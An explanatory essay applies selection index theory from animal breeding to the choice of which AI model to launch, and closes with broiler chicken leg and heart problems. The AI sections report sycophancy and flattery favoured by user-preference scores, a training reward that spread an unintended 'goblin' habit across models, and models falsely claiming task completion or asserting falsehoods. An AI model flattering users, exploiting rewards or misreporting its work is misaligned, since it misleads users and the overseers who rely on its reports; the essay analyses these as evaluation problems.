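# Selection index theory from animal breeding applied to the choice of which AI model to launch

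## How breeders combine several traits into one score

A selection index is a single score that breeders use to rank plants or animals on several traits at once. The breeder measures each trait on every candidate, multiplies each measurement by a coefficient, adds the results, and keeps the candidates with the highest totals as parents. Breeders use selection index theory, a part of quantitative genetics, to find the best coefficients and to predict how much each trait will change in the next generation, including traits that are not in the score.

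AI companies face a similar choice. They train several versions of a model, score each on capability, safety and user preference, and release one. Applying the breeders' theory to this choice is an analogy rather than an established practice. The analogy is hard to judge without knowing how the theory works on farms, where it has been used for some eighty years.

### The problem that Smith and Hazel solved

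Most breeders want to improve several traits at once. Julius van der Werf's course notes *Genetic change of multiple traits* (2005) list typical goals: a dairy cow that produces plenty of protein-rich milk and stays fertile and healthy, or a pig that grows fast without getting fat, has sound legs and bears large litters. Improving one trait can worsen another. Fast-growing pigs have smaller litters, high-yielding cows give milk with less fat, and Merino sheep that grow more wool grow coarser wool. A breeder who can keep only ten of two hundred rams therefore has to decide how much of one trait to give up for a gain in another.

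H. Fairfield Smith worked out how to combine several plant traits into one score in *A Discriminant Function for Plant Selection* (1936). He wanted to tell plant lines of high genetic worth from those of low genetic worth, but he couldn't observe genetic worth directly and had to infer it from how the plants looked in the field. To do this he used the discriminant function from statistics, which Fisher's *The Statistical Utilization of Multiple Measurements* (1938) describes as the linear function of several measurements that discriminates better than any other.

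Hazel (1943), in *The genetic basis for constructing selection indexes*, brought the method to livestock. A year earlier, Hazel and Jay Lush had compared such a score with older methods of selection. Hazel listed what a breeder must know before building an index: the relative economic value, standard deviation and heritability of each trait, and the phenotypic and genetic correlations between every pair of traits. A breeder needs eight numbers for two traits and 120 for ten traits, 90 of which are correlations.

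Breeders still use the result, called the Smith-Hazel index. *GH-mRNA expression and prediction of genetic improvement using selection index for body weight traits in turkeys* (2026) solves the same equation for body weight, leg length and breast width in Baladi turkeys.

### What a parent passes on

A trait is any quality that someone can measure: body weight, days to flowering, the straightness of a bird's walk. The measured value y has two parts,

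y = g + e

Here g is the breeding value, the part of an animal's merit that it passes on to its offspring, and e is everything else, such as feed, disease, position in the barn, and measurement error.

Heritability (h²) is the share of the variation in y that comes from variation in g. If weight has a heritability of 0.4 and the chosen parents weigh 10 kg more than the herd average, their offspring will weigh about 4 kg more than average. Walsh and Lynch give this rule, usually called the breeder's equation, in *Short-term Changes in the Mean*. The offspring of outstanding parents are generally less outstanding than the parents, because part of the parents' advantage came from e.

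The gain also depends on how strictly the breeder selects. Selection intensity, i, is the difference between the average score of the chosen parents and the average of all candidates, measured in standard deviations of the score used for ranking. If scores are normally distributed, keeping the top 5% gives an intensity of 2.06, keeping the top 25% gives 1.27, and keeping the top 38% gives 1. In van der Werf's example, the weight of calves at weaning has a heritability of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 17 kg, so selection at intensity 1 adds 1 × 0.4 × 17 = 6.8 kg per generation.

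Those heavier calves will also eat more. Some of the genes that affect weight affect appetite too, and the genetic correlation, meaning the correlation between the breeding values of the two traits, is 0.5 in this example. So a breeder who selects on weight and never looks at feed gets a change in feed intake anyway. Geneticists call it the correlated response:

correlated response = i × h₁ × r × σ₂

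where h₁ is the square root of the selected trait's heritability, r is the genetic correlation, and σ₂ is the standard deviation of breeding values for the other trait. With the cattle figures it comes to 0.32 kg of extra feed a day.

The correlation that a farmer can see in the barn differs from the genetic correlation because it mixes the effects of genes and environment. Walsh and Lynch point out that if two traits have no genetic correlation, selecting on one does not change the other in the next generation, however strongly the two are correlated in living animals. Two traits can also look unrelated in the barn even though selecting on one changes the other in the offspring.

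Breeders therefore keep two tables. P holds the variances and covariances of the measurements, and G holds those of the breeding values. (A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations.) Breeders can estimate P from the measurements alone, but to estimate G they usually need family records as well, because they use the resemblance between relatives to separate g from e.

### The index, step by step

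The economic weight of a trait, w, is the value of improving it by one unit while the other traits stay fixed. An animal's true merit is the sum of its breeding values, each multiplied by its economic weight:

H = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ, or in short H = w′g

The shorthand means: multiply the matching entries of the two lists and add. Nobody can observe H. What the breeder has is the list of measurements y, taken as deviations from the average, and from these the breeder builds an index with coefficients b:

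I = b₁y₁ + b₂y₂ + … + bₙyₙ, or in short I = b′y

The task is to find the b that makes I follow H as closely as possible. One natural yardstick is the average squared gap between them, which works out as

E(H − I)² = w′Gw + b′Pb − 2w′Gb

The term w′Gw is the variance of true merit, b′Pb is the variance of the index, and w′Gb is the covariance between the two. That covariance involves G and not P because e has no relation to g. Only the last two terms depend on b. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives 2Pb − 2Gw = 0, and so

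b = P⁻¹Gw

The same b also maximises the correlation between index and true merit, and with it the gain in merit at any given selection intensity.

The response of each trait takes two more steps. Chosen parents stand i standard deviations above average on the index, which is i√(b′Pb) index points. For every index point, the breeding value of a trait rises on average by its covariance with the index divided by the variance of the index. For all traits together that is the list Gb/(b′Pb). Multiplying the two expressions gives

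response per generation = i · Gb / √(b′Pb)

This formula holds for any b, so a breeder can use it to check a score that someone else has already chosen. It also applies to a trait outside the score if the breeder knows that trait's genetic covariances with the traits in the score.

### Why the coefficients differ from the economic weights

A trait's economic weight is the value of a change in that trait. Its coefficient in the index also depends on how much of a measured difference the offspring will inherit, and on how much the measurement indicates about the other traits. When the traits have no genetic or phenotypic correlations, each coefficient is the economic weight multiplied by the heritability, so a trait with a heritability of 0.1 enters the index at a tenth of its economic weight.

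Correlations between traits can even give a trait's coefficient the opposite sign from its value. Suppose the cattle breeder values a kilogram of weight at 1 and a kilogram of daily feed at −4. Van der Werf calculates that the best coefficients are 0.331 for weight and −0.218 for feed, a ratio of about 1 to −0.66 rather than 1 to −4. If feed is valued at 0, its coefficient becomes +0.692, because an animal that eats more probably carries genes for growth. The coefficient is still positive at a value of −0.5, which van der Werf thinks more realistic than −4. In that case the breeder does best by favouring animals that eat more, even though feed is an expense.

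The vector GP⁻¹y contains the predicted breeding value for each trait, based on all the measurements together. The index is the sum of these predictions, each multiplied by its economic weight. Genetic evaluation schemes commonly publish such predictions, and a farmer can apply the economic weights, w, to them directly because they already include the discounting. This works only if the predictions come from a joint analysis of all the traits. Predictions from separate analyses of each trait need a further correction for the correlations between traits.

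### What the mathematics assumes

The formulas assume a linear relation between the index and true merit, which holds if measurements and breeding values follow a joint normal distribution. Walsh and Lynch show that if the relation is not linear, two groups of parents with the same average can have offspring with different averages, so the parents' average is no longer enough to predict the offspring's. Selection itself makes the distribution at least slightly non-normal.

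They also treat merit as linear, so a surplus in one trait makes up for a shortfall in another at a constant rate. Van der Werf doubts that this always holds for a company selling breeding stock. If its animals fall below what customers will accept on some trait, the company should work on that trait alone until it is acceptable again. Some breeders set minimum standards for this reason, though van der Werf still considers the index the best method when merit is only slightly nonlinear.

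The derivation takes the tables P and G as known, but breeders have to estimate them, and G is harder to estimate than P. Errors in the estimates can mean that adding a second trait makes predictions less accurate. Van der Werf gives the case of a trait with heritability 0.1 alongside another with heritability 0.5, where the true genetic correlation is 0.5 and the environmental correlation is −0.5. With the right correlations, adding the second trait's records makes predictions for the first 25% more accurate. If the breeder instead assumes a genetic correlation of −0.2 and an environmental correlation of 0.2, both with the wrong sign, accuracy is 36% lower than if the second trait were ignored. In calculations by Sales and Hill that van der Werf reproduces, estimating the correlations well enough takes about 200 records when the second trait can add 39% to the response, but nearly 18,000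 when it can add only 0.5%.

Finally, P and G must stay constant, which they do only approximately, because selection changes how common each gene variant is and so alters the variances. Walsh and Lynch say the response to selection is reasonably predictable after one generation but much less so after many.

### A worked example: growth and legs

Consider a flock of birds raised for meat, with two traits, growth and leg health. Both are in phenotypic standard deviations, meaning standard deviations of the measured values, and higher is better for both. Growth has a heritability of 0.4 and leg health 0.1. The two measurements have no correlation, but the breeding values have a covariance of −0.08, which corresponds to a genetic correlation of −0.4. Written row by row,

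P = [1, 0; 0, 1] and G = [0.40, −0.08; −0.08, 0.10]

These are round numbers, but real ones are similar. *Genetic basis of leg health and its relationship with body weight* (Kapell, Hocking and colleagues, 2017) analysed records on about 336,000 turkeys from four purebred lines of the breeding company Aviagen, where several of the researchers worked. Trained scorers watched each bird walk from behind and graded its gait from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). In line D, body weight had a heritability of 0.43 and gait 0.13. The genetic correlation between high weight and bad gait was 0.47, but the phenotypic correlation was only 0.07, so anyone looking at the birds would have seen almost no connection.

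A breeder who ranks the flock on growth alone, at intensity 1, uses coefficients of 1 for growth and 0 for legs. The response formula predicts a change of +0.40 in growth and −0.08 in legs per generation. The decline in legs doesn't show in the chosen parents, because the two measurements are uncorrelated and the fast growers therefore walk as well, on average, as the rest of the flock. Their genes for legs are slightly worse than average and their environment happened to make up the difference, but their offspring inherit only the genes.

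Now let the breeder care about legs exactly as much as growth, so that both economic weights are 1. Because P is the identity matrix, b is simply Gw:

- coefficient for growth: 0.40 − 0.08 = 0.32
- coefficient for legs: −0.08 + 0.10 = 0.02
- standard deviation of the index: √(0.32² + 0.02²) = 0.3206
- response in growth: (0.40 × 0.32 − 0.08 × 0.02) / 0.3206 = +0.39
- response in legs: (−0.08 × 0.32 + 0.10 × 0.02) / 0.3206 = −0.07

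Leg health still declines, at about nine-tenths of the former rate. The leg score's coefficient in the index is one-sixteenth of growth's, so it hardly affects which birds the breeder keeps. If the breeder kept only the top 5%, leg health would fall by 0.15 standard deviations per generation, or about 1.5 over ten generations if P and G stayed the same.

To keep legs unchanged, the breeder needs −0.08b₁ + 0.10b₂ = 0, so the coefficient for legs must be 0.8 times the coefficient for growth. Solving b = Gw for the economic weights shows that the weight on legs must be 2.44 times the weight on growth. The gain in growth then drops by about a third, to 0.26. The same calculation for other weights gives the following results.

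| Economic weight on legs (growth = 1) | Coefficient, growth | Coefficient, legs | Response, growth | Response, legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | −0.08 | +0.41 | −0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.00 | +0.40 | −0.08 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.02 | +0.39 | −0.07 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.12 | +0.32 | −0.03 |
| 2.44 | 0.20 | 0.16 | +0.26 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.22 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| 4.16 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.00 | +0.08 |

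In the top row, the breeder places no value on legs but measures them anyway. The best index lowers an animal's score for good legs because they are evidence of genes for slow growth. Legs then decline by 0.10, compared with 0.08 if they had not been measured. At a weight of 0.8, the leg coefficient is zero, so a breeder who values legs nearly as much as growth chooses the same parents as one who neither values nor measures legs. Both traits improve only at weights between 2.44 and 4.16, where growth improves slowly.

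So a trait with a positive weight may not improve. Legs get worse in the original example because the genetic correlation is negative and the leg score contains so little heritable information. If legs also had a heritability of 0.4, and the genetic correlation stayed at −0.4, equal economic weights would improve both traits by 0.17. The best index gets most of its gain from the trait where a high score reliably means good genes, and the other trait moves in the direction set by the genetic correlation.

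The phrase "equal weights" is also ambiguous, because it can mean equal economic weights or equal *coefficients*. If the breeder skips the matrices and just adds the two standardised scores, the coefficients are equal, and the response per generation is +0.23 for growth and +0.01 for legs. Legs improve slightly in this flock, whereas they get worse under the index built from equal economic weights. But the simple sum is the worse index by the breeder's own economic weights, because it raises total merit by 0.24 per generation instead of 0.32.

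The results for turkey line D are much like those in the example. In the same formulas, the estimates from Kapell and colleagues imply that selecting on body weight alone worsens gait by 0.11 standard deviations per generation, and that equal economic weights worsen it by 0.09. Gait holds steady only when its economic weight is about 2.1 times that of growth. Kapell and colleagues conclude that a balanced breeding goal can include leg health effectively in a commercial programme. The calculation is consistent with this if a balanced goal gives gait much more economic weight than growth.

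By the breeder's stated values, letting legs decline at equal weights gives the best total. The gain of 0.39 and loss of 0.07 add up to 0.32, while holding legs level would reduce the total to 0.26. Van der Werf warns breeders that the optimal index may lower a trait they want to raise. In the cattle example, feed intake kept rising at economic weights of −4, −6 and −8. It fell only at −10, where the gain in body weight was 4.29 kg, down from 6.68 kg. Van der Werf thought any weight beyond −1 priced feed too high, and concluded that the breeder should accept the higher feed intake.

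That argument depends on accurate economic weights, and the outcome is very sensitive to them when traits are unfavourably correlated. In Merino sheep, realistic changes in the premium for fine wool can shift the best policy from breeding for more wool of the same fineness to breeding for the same amount of finer wool. Weights taken from market prices can also be fundamentally wrong, because they omit harms that nobody pays to avoid. If buyers pay by the kilogram and nobody pays for a bird that walks well, the weight will leave out most of the harm that bad legs do to the bird.

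A breeder who rejects the predicted outcome can choose a different one in advance, using a restricted index to keep a particular trait unchanged or a desired-gains index to aim for chosen proportions of change across traits. Van der Werf advises working out which economic weights would have produced the same result, then asking whether anyone believes those weights. In the flock selected for growth and leg health, a breeder who insists on keeping leg health unchanged is acting as if one standard deviation of leg health were worth 2.44 standard deviations of growth.

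## What is being selected when a developer chooses a model

AI developers produce candidate models by post-training a base model, which is a network trained to predict text. They fine-tune it on example answers and reward it for answers that score well. Changing the examples, the rewards or the stopping point produces a different model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how staff test many small adjustments separately, combine them into one updated model, check it for capability and safety, and try it on a small number of users before launch.

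Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, saves snapshots of a model during training. For Claude Opus 4.6, it tested several ordinary snapshots, several "helpful-only" ones without safeguards, and the final release candidate (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Outside evaluators also test different versions, and their findings contribute to the launch decision, according to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

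Developers don't always release their highest-scoring model. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covers an unreleased "Model 2", which scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests that Anthropic may have specialised Model 2 for internal work or thought it too capable or dangerous to release.

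OpenAI presents the launch as a judgement on all the results together and mentions no formula. But anyone who consistently trades one score against another is using weights, even if they never write them down. Breeders can recover such weights from past choices. If s lists how far the chosen animals were above average on each trait, and P is the phenotypic covariance matrix of the traits, the coefficients behind the choice are proportional to P⁻¹s. A developer with records of past candidates and launches could do the same calculation.

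### Matching the terms

| On the farm | At a model launch |
|---|---|
| Herd or flock | The set of candidate models |
| Measured trait | Evaluation score |
| Breeding value | The quality a candidate would show across all its real use |
| Heritability | Reliability, the share of variation in a score that reflects true differences |
| Economic weight | The value the developer places on one unit of a quality |
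| P and G | Variances and covariances of the scores, and of the true qualities |
| Selection intensity | How far the chosen candidate stands above average, which depends on the number of candidates |
| Parents | The shipped model, if its weights, data or training recipe feed the next one |

The analogy is weakest for heritability. Heritability can be low because of measurement error, or because a parent has real advantages it cannot pass on, such as weight gained from good feeding. A developer ships the chosen candidate itself, so users get all of its real advantages and lose only the part of its score that came from measurement error. Heritability combines this loss with the loss between parent and offspring, but for models the two have to be kept separate, because how much a later model inherits is a different quantity.

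### A single launch

The derivation of the Smith-Hazel index requires only noisy scores and their covariances with the qualities the chooser cares about, so the index also applies to candidates that have no offspring. A developer picking the best of k candidates can use b = P⁻¹Gw to build the index and i · Gb / √(b′Pb) to predict how the chosen model will differ from the average candidate, with G now describing the true qualities.

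Estimating G may be easier for a developer than for a breeder, because a developer can run the same test twice on every candidate, with fresh questions and graders. If the errors in the two runs are independent, the covariance between the runs estimates the variance of the true quality. Likewise, if two different tests have unrelated errors, the covariance between their scores estimates the covariance between the two qualities, without family records. The errors may be related when the same people judge both traits, because a user who enjoys flattery may also rate a flattering answer as more accurate. Repeating a test reveals only random error, so a test that measures the wrong thing can still look reliable.

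Take five candidates and suppose that the developer ships the one with the highest user-preference score. Let that score have a reliability of 0.64, and let the correlation between true preference and true honesty be −0.3. (These numbers are invented.) The best of five stands on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected change in honesty is

1.16 × √0.64 × (−0.3) = −0.28

standard deviations, compared with the average candidate. This loss is present in the model that ships. In the flock selected for growth, the decline in legs appeared only in the offspring, but here a good enough honesty test would show the loss before launch.

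### What the next model inherits

Losses of 0.28 add up over successive choices only if later candidates resemble the shipped model. If the developer trains the next five candidates without using anything from that model, they start from the old average, and the next choice again results in a loss of 0.28.

Let λ be the share of the shipped model's difference from the original average that carries over to the average of the next batch. If the choice costs s each time, the total after n launches is

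s(1 + λ + λ² + … + λⁿ⁻¹)

With s = 0.28 and λ = 0.5, the loss levels off at 0.56. With λ = 0.9, it reaches 1.8 after ten launches and approaches 2.8 in the long run. With λ = 1, it reaches 2.8 after ten launches and keeps growing. For breeding values in farm animals, λ = 1, because the offspring's average breeding value is expected to equal that of their parents. No developer has published a λ for a trait such as honesty, so the best available evidence is about how one model can affect the next.

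Models inherit most literally through their weights, when a developer fine-tunes an existing model and then fine-tunes the result. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a family tree with an original pretrained model at the root and exactly one parent for every other model. Some models have several parents, because developers also average the weights of different models. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) argues that lineage matters in predicting a model's performance, and it counts these merged models separately from fine-tuned ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) looks at two million models on the sharing site Hugging Face and reports that traits often stay the same from parent to child. However, it concentrates on licence, language and task, so it is weak evidence about whether models inherit honesty or a tendency to flatter.

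Commercial updates may work differently. OpenAI says that each ChatGPT update involves new post-training, and that post-training starts from a pretrained base model. Read literally, this means successive updates are siblings with a common base, and an update would not inherit the changes that post-training made to the previous one's weights.

A launched model could still become a parent of later models through their training data. OpenAI fine-tunes on ideal responses written by humans "or existing models", and Anthropic trains partly on synthetic data from other models. Neither company identifies the models that supplied the text. An unreleased model could also supply such text, in which case the launch decision would not determine which model becomes a parent.

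Developers also keep the recipe that worked last time, meaning its reward signals, filters and settings. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2025) distinguishes systems that pass on only the starting point for learning from those that pass on the learned parameters. Animals mostly pass on only the starting point. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) stresses that when a generation of animals dies, everything it learned is lost. A developer who restarts from the base model with an improved recipe is in much the same position. One who fine-tunes the last model passes on what it learned, which biologists would call Lamarckian inheritance.

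OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a trait that spread across several models without anyone scoring it. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, this reward tended to favour answers mentioning goblins or gremlins over answers to the same problem that didn't. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. During training, however, these mentions increased at nearly the same relative rate in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it.

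Staff then found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had begun training that model before finding the cause, and the habit increased again even though GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality. So a trait that nobody is monitoring can pass from one model to another through the training recipe, reused outputs, or both. The case doesn't show that choosing between finished candidates causes this drift, because the pressure here came from a reward used in training.

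### Breeding, natural selection and A/B tests

The comparison with breeding comes from an older argument about whether training can give an AI system the goals its developers want. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare training with natural selection. Evolution favoured humans who left descendants, yet people use contraception, so a system trained hard for one goal may pursue another.

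Selective breeding is arguably a closer match, because breeders choose both the environment and the standard of success, just as developers choose the training text and the rewards. The favourite example is dogs, which were bred to get on with people, and most breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested that humans bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human behaviour, though he expects the process to stop working at some level far beyond present human abilities.

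The breeding analogy draws objections from both directions. Training looks more precise than breeding, because gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts every weight in response to the training examples, while a breeder has to wait for a useful variant to turn up. But a dog breeder starts with an animal whose core traits are known and can stretch them only so far. Defenders of the natural-selection analogy add that the danger comes from moving to a world with many more possible actions, as humans did, and that a breeder's results at home don't test for that.

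Most of this dispute concerns what happens during training. The breeding comparison better fits the choice among finished models, because there the developer scores whole candidates, keeps one and drops the rest.

A related argument is that A/B tests act as an evolutionary filter when a company ships only the updates that raise user metrics. If the updates were random, this would be an evolutionary algorithm. The worry is that companies will mostly track whether users come back, which a model can achieve by flattering them as well as by helping them. This worry has some basis, since OpenAI lists usage patterns among its A/B metrics, along with thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences.

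The argument includes a concession that the filter is weak, because each test supplies only about one bit of information (ship or don't ship), and that it has probably not shaped model behaviour much so far. At one bit each, OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year would supply five bits. Choosing one of twenty candidates supplies a little over four.

The number of bits limits how precisely the tests can specify a model, but it is a poor guide to harm, because how far a trait moves also depends on how much the candidates differ. The better of two candidates scores, on average, 0.56 standard deviations above the mean on the measure used to choose. If the two differ greatly in how much they flatter users, the single bit used to choose between them can change the product a lot.

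### One equation for choosing and retraining

Frank offers a way to put selection and training in the same account. He starts from the Price equation, which splits any change in the average of a trait θ into two terms:

change in average θ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

Here w is a candidate's relative success, which measures how much it contributes to the next round, and Δθ is the change in the trait between a contributor and the models that follow from it. If only the shipped model out of k candidates contributes, it has w = k and the others have w = 0. The covariance term is then the shipped model's trait value minus the batch average, and the other term is the next batch's average minus the shipped model's trait value.

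Suppose five candidates average 80 on an honesty scale, the developer launches one that scores 78, and the next batch averages 83. The choice lowered honesty by 2 points and retraining raised it by 5, for a net gain of 3. Someone who looked only at the batch averages would see honesty improving and could miss that the launch decision had lowered it.

Frank uses the Price equation to derive a general form for learning and selection, in which the change equals a metric multiplied by a force, plus bias and noise. The breeder's response formula fits the product of metric and force. G is the metric, since a trait changes easily when it has plenty of heritable variation, and the force is b multiplied by i/√(b′Pb). In gradient descent, the force is the slope of performance with respect to the parameters. Bias covers processes that change the parameters directly rather than through the force of performance.

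This makes the mathematical relationship exact, but Frank explicitly calls the law a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. It would hold whether launch decisions mattered enormously or hardly at all. In breeding, the term that corresponds to retraining is close to zero on average when θ is a breeding value. For AI models, it could easily be the larger of the two terms, and the only way to find out is to measure successive batches.

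### Where the comparison strains

A breeder may choose among hundreds of rams, a developer perhaps among a handful of finished models. Selection intensity falls less than proportionally as the number of candidates shrinks. It is 1.87 for the best of twenty, 1.54 for the best of ten, 1.16 for the best of five and 0.56 for the better of two. Chance is a bigger problem. In the invented example, the shipped model has about a 61% probability of being less honest than a typical candidate, so an observer can learn almost nothing from one launch. After ten launches with full inheritance, the probability that honesty has fallen is only about 82%.

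Estimating the tables is even harder. Five candidates give at most four independent differences, so a P for ten tests estimated from them alone has no inverse, and the developer cannot compute the index. The developer would have to pool results from earlier launches or use snapshots, but snapshots from a single training run resemble each other more than independent candidates do. Testing small adjustments before the final model adds many more occasions for selection, and many more records if the developer keeps them.

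Engineers change a model because they expect a particular improvement, so the differences between candidates aren't random like mutations. The response formula works without random variation, as long as the candidates differ and the relation between index and trait is roughly linear. Design matters more for the retraining term, because engineers can push the next batch away from a fault, but only if they have noticed it. They designed the Nerdy reward, for example, but didn't intend the goblins. If the candidates come from two very different recipes, the bell curve describes them badly, and the developer should compare them directly on as many traits as possible.

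Shifting covariances seem to be the most damaging objection to forecasts over many launches. Selection in a herd alters P and G slowly, but a developer can alter them on purpose in one training run. Anthropic writes that any cyber skill in Claude Sonnet 5 probably comes from its general capabilities and not from targeted training. A breeder would call this a correlated response. The link between general capability and cyber skill was weaker in Claude Opus 5. Anthropic rates that model comparable to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on many evaluations, but thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that it is less capable at cyber offence, in part because the company avoided the relevant training. A covariance estimated on earlier models would have predicted too much cyber skill.

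A model can improve on one part of a trait and get worse on another. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task, but more willing than recent ones to assert low-harm falsehoods when a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) called for them. A single honesty score would have averaged over this difference. Tests can also stop being informative. Anthropic called the result of one test of influence campaigns inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated. Once every candidate scores near the top of a test, the test's reliability falls towards zero, and the index gives it hardly any weight, however much the trait matters.

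*Retraining and patching.* A breeder needs generations to correct lameness in a flock, whereas OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days. Developers can also add an instruction to the prompt or a filter around the model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests on the company's website better when the system prompt included safety instructions. OpenAI also used a prompt instruction to suppress references to goblins in Codex, its coding tool.

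In breeding terms, a patch is a change to the environment. A lame bird given better bedding may walk well, but its chicks inherit the same legs. Similarly, a prompt doesn't change the weights, so a model fine-tuned from them can have the fault again, as can a model trained with the same reward. For a deeper repair, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of the training data. Developers therefore have much faster remedies than breeders once they know what has gone wrong. Hidden deterioration can last only until someone measures the trait and acts on the measurement.

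## Broiler chickens: fast growth, weak legs and strained hearts

Broilers are chickens raised for meat. The modern industry grew out of the "Chicken of Tomorrow" contest, which began in 1945. According to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*, breeders crossed the winning lines to produce the first commercial hybrids. They have since selected mainly for fast growth, efficient use of feed and a large breast. Breast meat became more important as shoppers mostly stopped buying whole chickens. American companies sold 83% of their broilers whole in 1962 and only 11% in 2005.

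Early breeders had limited statistical tools, so they concentrated on traits that were valuable, heritable and easy to measure. Weighing a chicken requires only a scale, but scoring its legs takes training and time. Van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021), in *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production*, report that breeders across livestock farming neglected health and welfare traits because these were harder or more expensive to record. A broiler's legs, heart and immune system therefore had index coefficients close to zero, and changed mainly as correlated responses to selection for growth.

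### How much the birds changed

Comparing old farm records with new ones mixes the effects of breeding with those of better feed and housing. Researchers can avoid this by raising old and modern strains together. Canadian geneticists made this possible by founding a flock of meat chickens in 1957 and breeding it without selection, so its descendants still resemble the broilers of that time.

Havenstein and colleagues (1994), in *Growth, livability, and feed conversion of 1957 vs 1991 broilers*, compared birds descended from this flock with a 1991 commercial strain. Some birds of each strain ate a typical 1957 diet and others a typical 1991 diet. Havenstein's group later repeated the experiment with the 2001 version of the Ross 308, a commercial broiler from Aviagen, in *Growth, livability, and feed conversion of 1957 versus 2001 broilers* (2003). The average weights at 42 days were:

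| | 1957 feed | 2001 feed |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 strain | 539 g | 578 g |
| 2001 Ross 308 | 2,126 g | 2,672 g |

The Ross 308, a modern bird, weighed five times as much on modern feed as the 1957 bird did on old feed, a gap of 2,133 g. Changing only the strain added 1,587 g on the old feed and 2,094 g on the modern feed, or 74% and 98% of the gap. The average, 86%, agrees with the usual estimate that breeding accounts for 85–90% of the increase. The percentages differ because selection also changed how much a bird benefits from modern feed, which added 546 g to the Ross 308 and only 39 g to the 1957 bird.

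The Ross 308 on modern feed reached 1,815 g in 32 days and ate 1.47 g of feed for each gram it gained. The 1957 strain on feed from its own era would have needed 101 days to reach that weight and 4.42 g of feed per gram gained.

Zuidhof's team at the University of Alberta fed identical diets to 180 chicks from each of three strains: one from 1957, one from 1978 and the Ross 308 of 2005. At 56 days, the 1957 birds averaged 905 g and the Ross 308 about 4.2 kg. The main breast muscle was also about 80% larger relative to body size in the Ross 308 than in the 1957 birds. The 1957 birds spilled a lot of feed, so the experiment somewhat exaggerates the improvement in feed efficiency, but spillage can't explain a more than fourfold difference in weight.

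### What happened to the legs

Havenstein's group also checked the birds for tibial dyschondroplasia, in which a plug of cartilage in the shin fails to turn into bone. At 42 days they found it in 48.6% of the commercial birds on 1991 feed and 25.6% of those on 1957 feed. The figure for the 1957 strain was about 1.2% on both diets.

On the same old-fashioned feed, in the same kind of pen, the commercial strain had about twenty times as many lesions, which is good evidence that breeding had made the birds vulnerable. Feed also mattered, but only for the commercial birds. Other experiments confirm that selection can greatly change how common the lesion is. *Twenty-five years of selection for improved leg health in purebred broiler lines* (Kapell, Hill and colleagues, 2012) cites one in which researchers bred one line for the lesion and another against it. The lesion rates in these lines reached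 98% and 5%, compared with 30% in a control line.

A bird can have this lesion and still walk normally, so the figures don't measure how many birds were lame. The best source on lameness is a British survey, *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles, Kestin and colleagues, 2008). Veterinarians visited 176 flocks belonging to five companies that produced more than half of the country's broilers. About three days before slaughter, they watched at least 250 birds per flock walk and scored each from 0 (normal) to 5 (unable to stand). At an average age of 40 days, 27.6% of birds scored 3 or worse, and 3.3% could barely walk or could not stand.

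Birds that score 3 or worse may well be in pain. The FAO, the United Nations food agency, notes that lame birds generally walk better when given painkillers, and that in one experiment lame birds preferred feed containing a painkiller while sound birds did not. The survey probably understated the problem, because the companies had volunteered and farms had already culled many of the worst cases.

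Management made a large difference. On first visits, 8.5% of one company's birds scored 3 or worse, compared with 23% to 30% at the other four. Knowles and colleagues estimated that a flock's average score worsened by 0.048 for each extra day of age and improved by 0.079 for each extra hour of darkness. Replacing one of the two main commercial breeds with the other improved it by 0.24, as much as being five days younger or having three more hours of darkness.

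But most of the helpful practices probably work by slowing growth. Birds eat little or nothing in the dark, digest whole wheat slowly and eat less when the pellets are broken. The survey included no unselected birds, so it can't separate the effect of fifty years of breeding from that of modern housing. Havenstein's experiment can separate them, although it covers only one commercial strain.

### Hearts, immune systems and breeding hens

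By 42 days, 9.1% of the commercial birds in the 1994 experiment had died, compared with 3.3% of the 1957 strain. Most deaths in the old strain came in the first three weeks. Commercial birds died throughout the experiment, and most of the later deaths were from ascites or "flip-overs", sudden deaths that typically leave the bird on its back. In the 2003 experiment, mortality was low in both strains, but the modern strain's rate was still about double the old strain's.

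Ascites is a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, often caused by failure of the right side of the heart. A large mass of muscle needs a lot of oxygen, so the heart pumps more blood through the lungs. If the lung vessels are too narrow for the extra flow, pressure rises and overloads the right ventricle. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* attributes the disorder to muscles that have outgrown the heart and lungs, and cites a comparison in which the faster-growing of two strains had more deaths from it.

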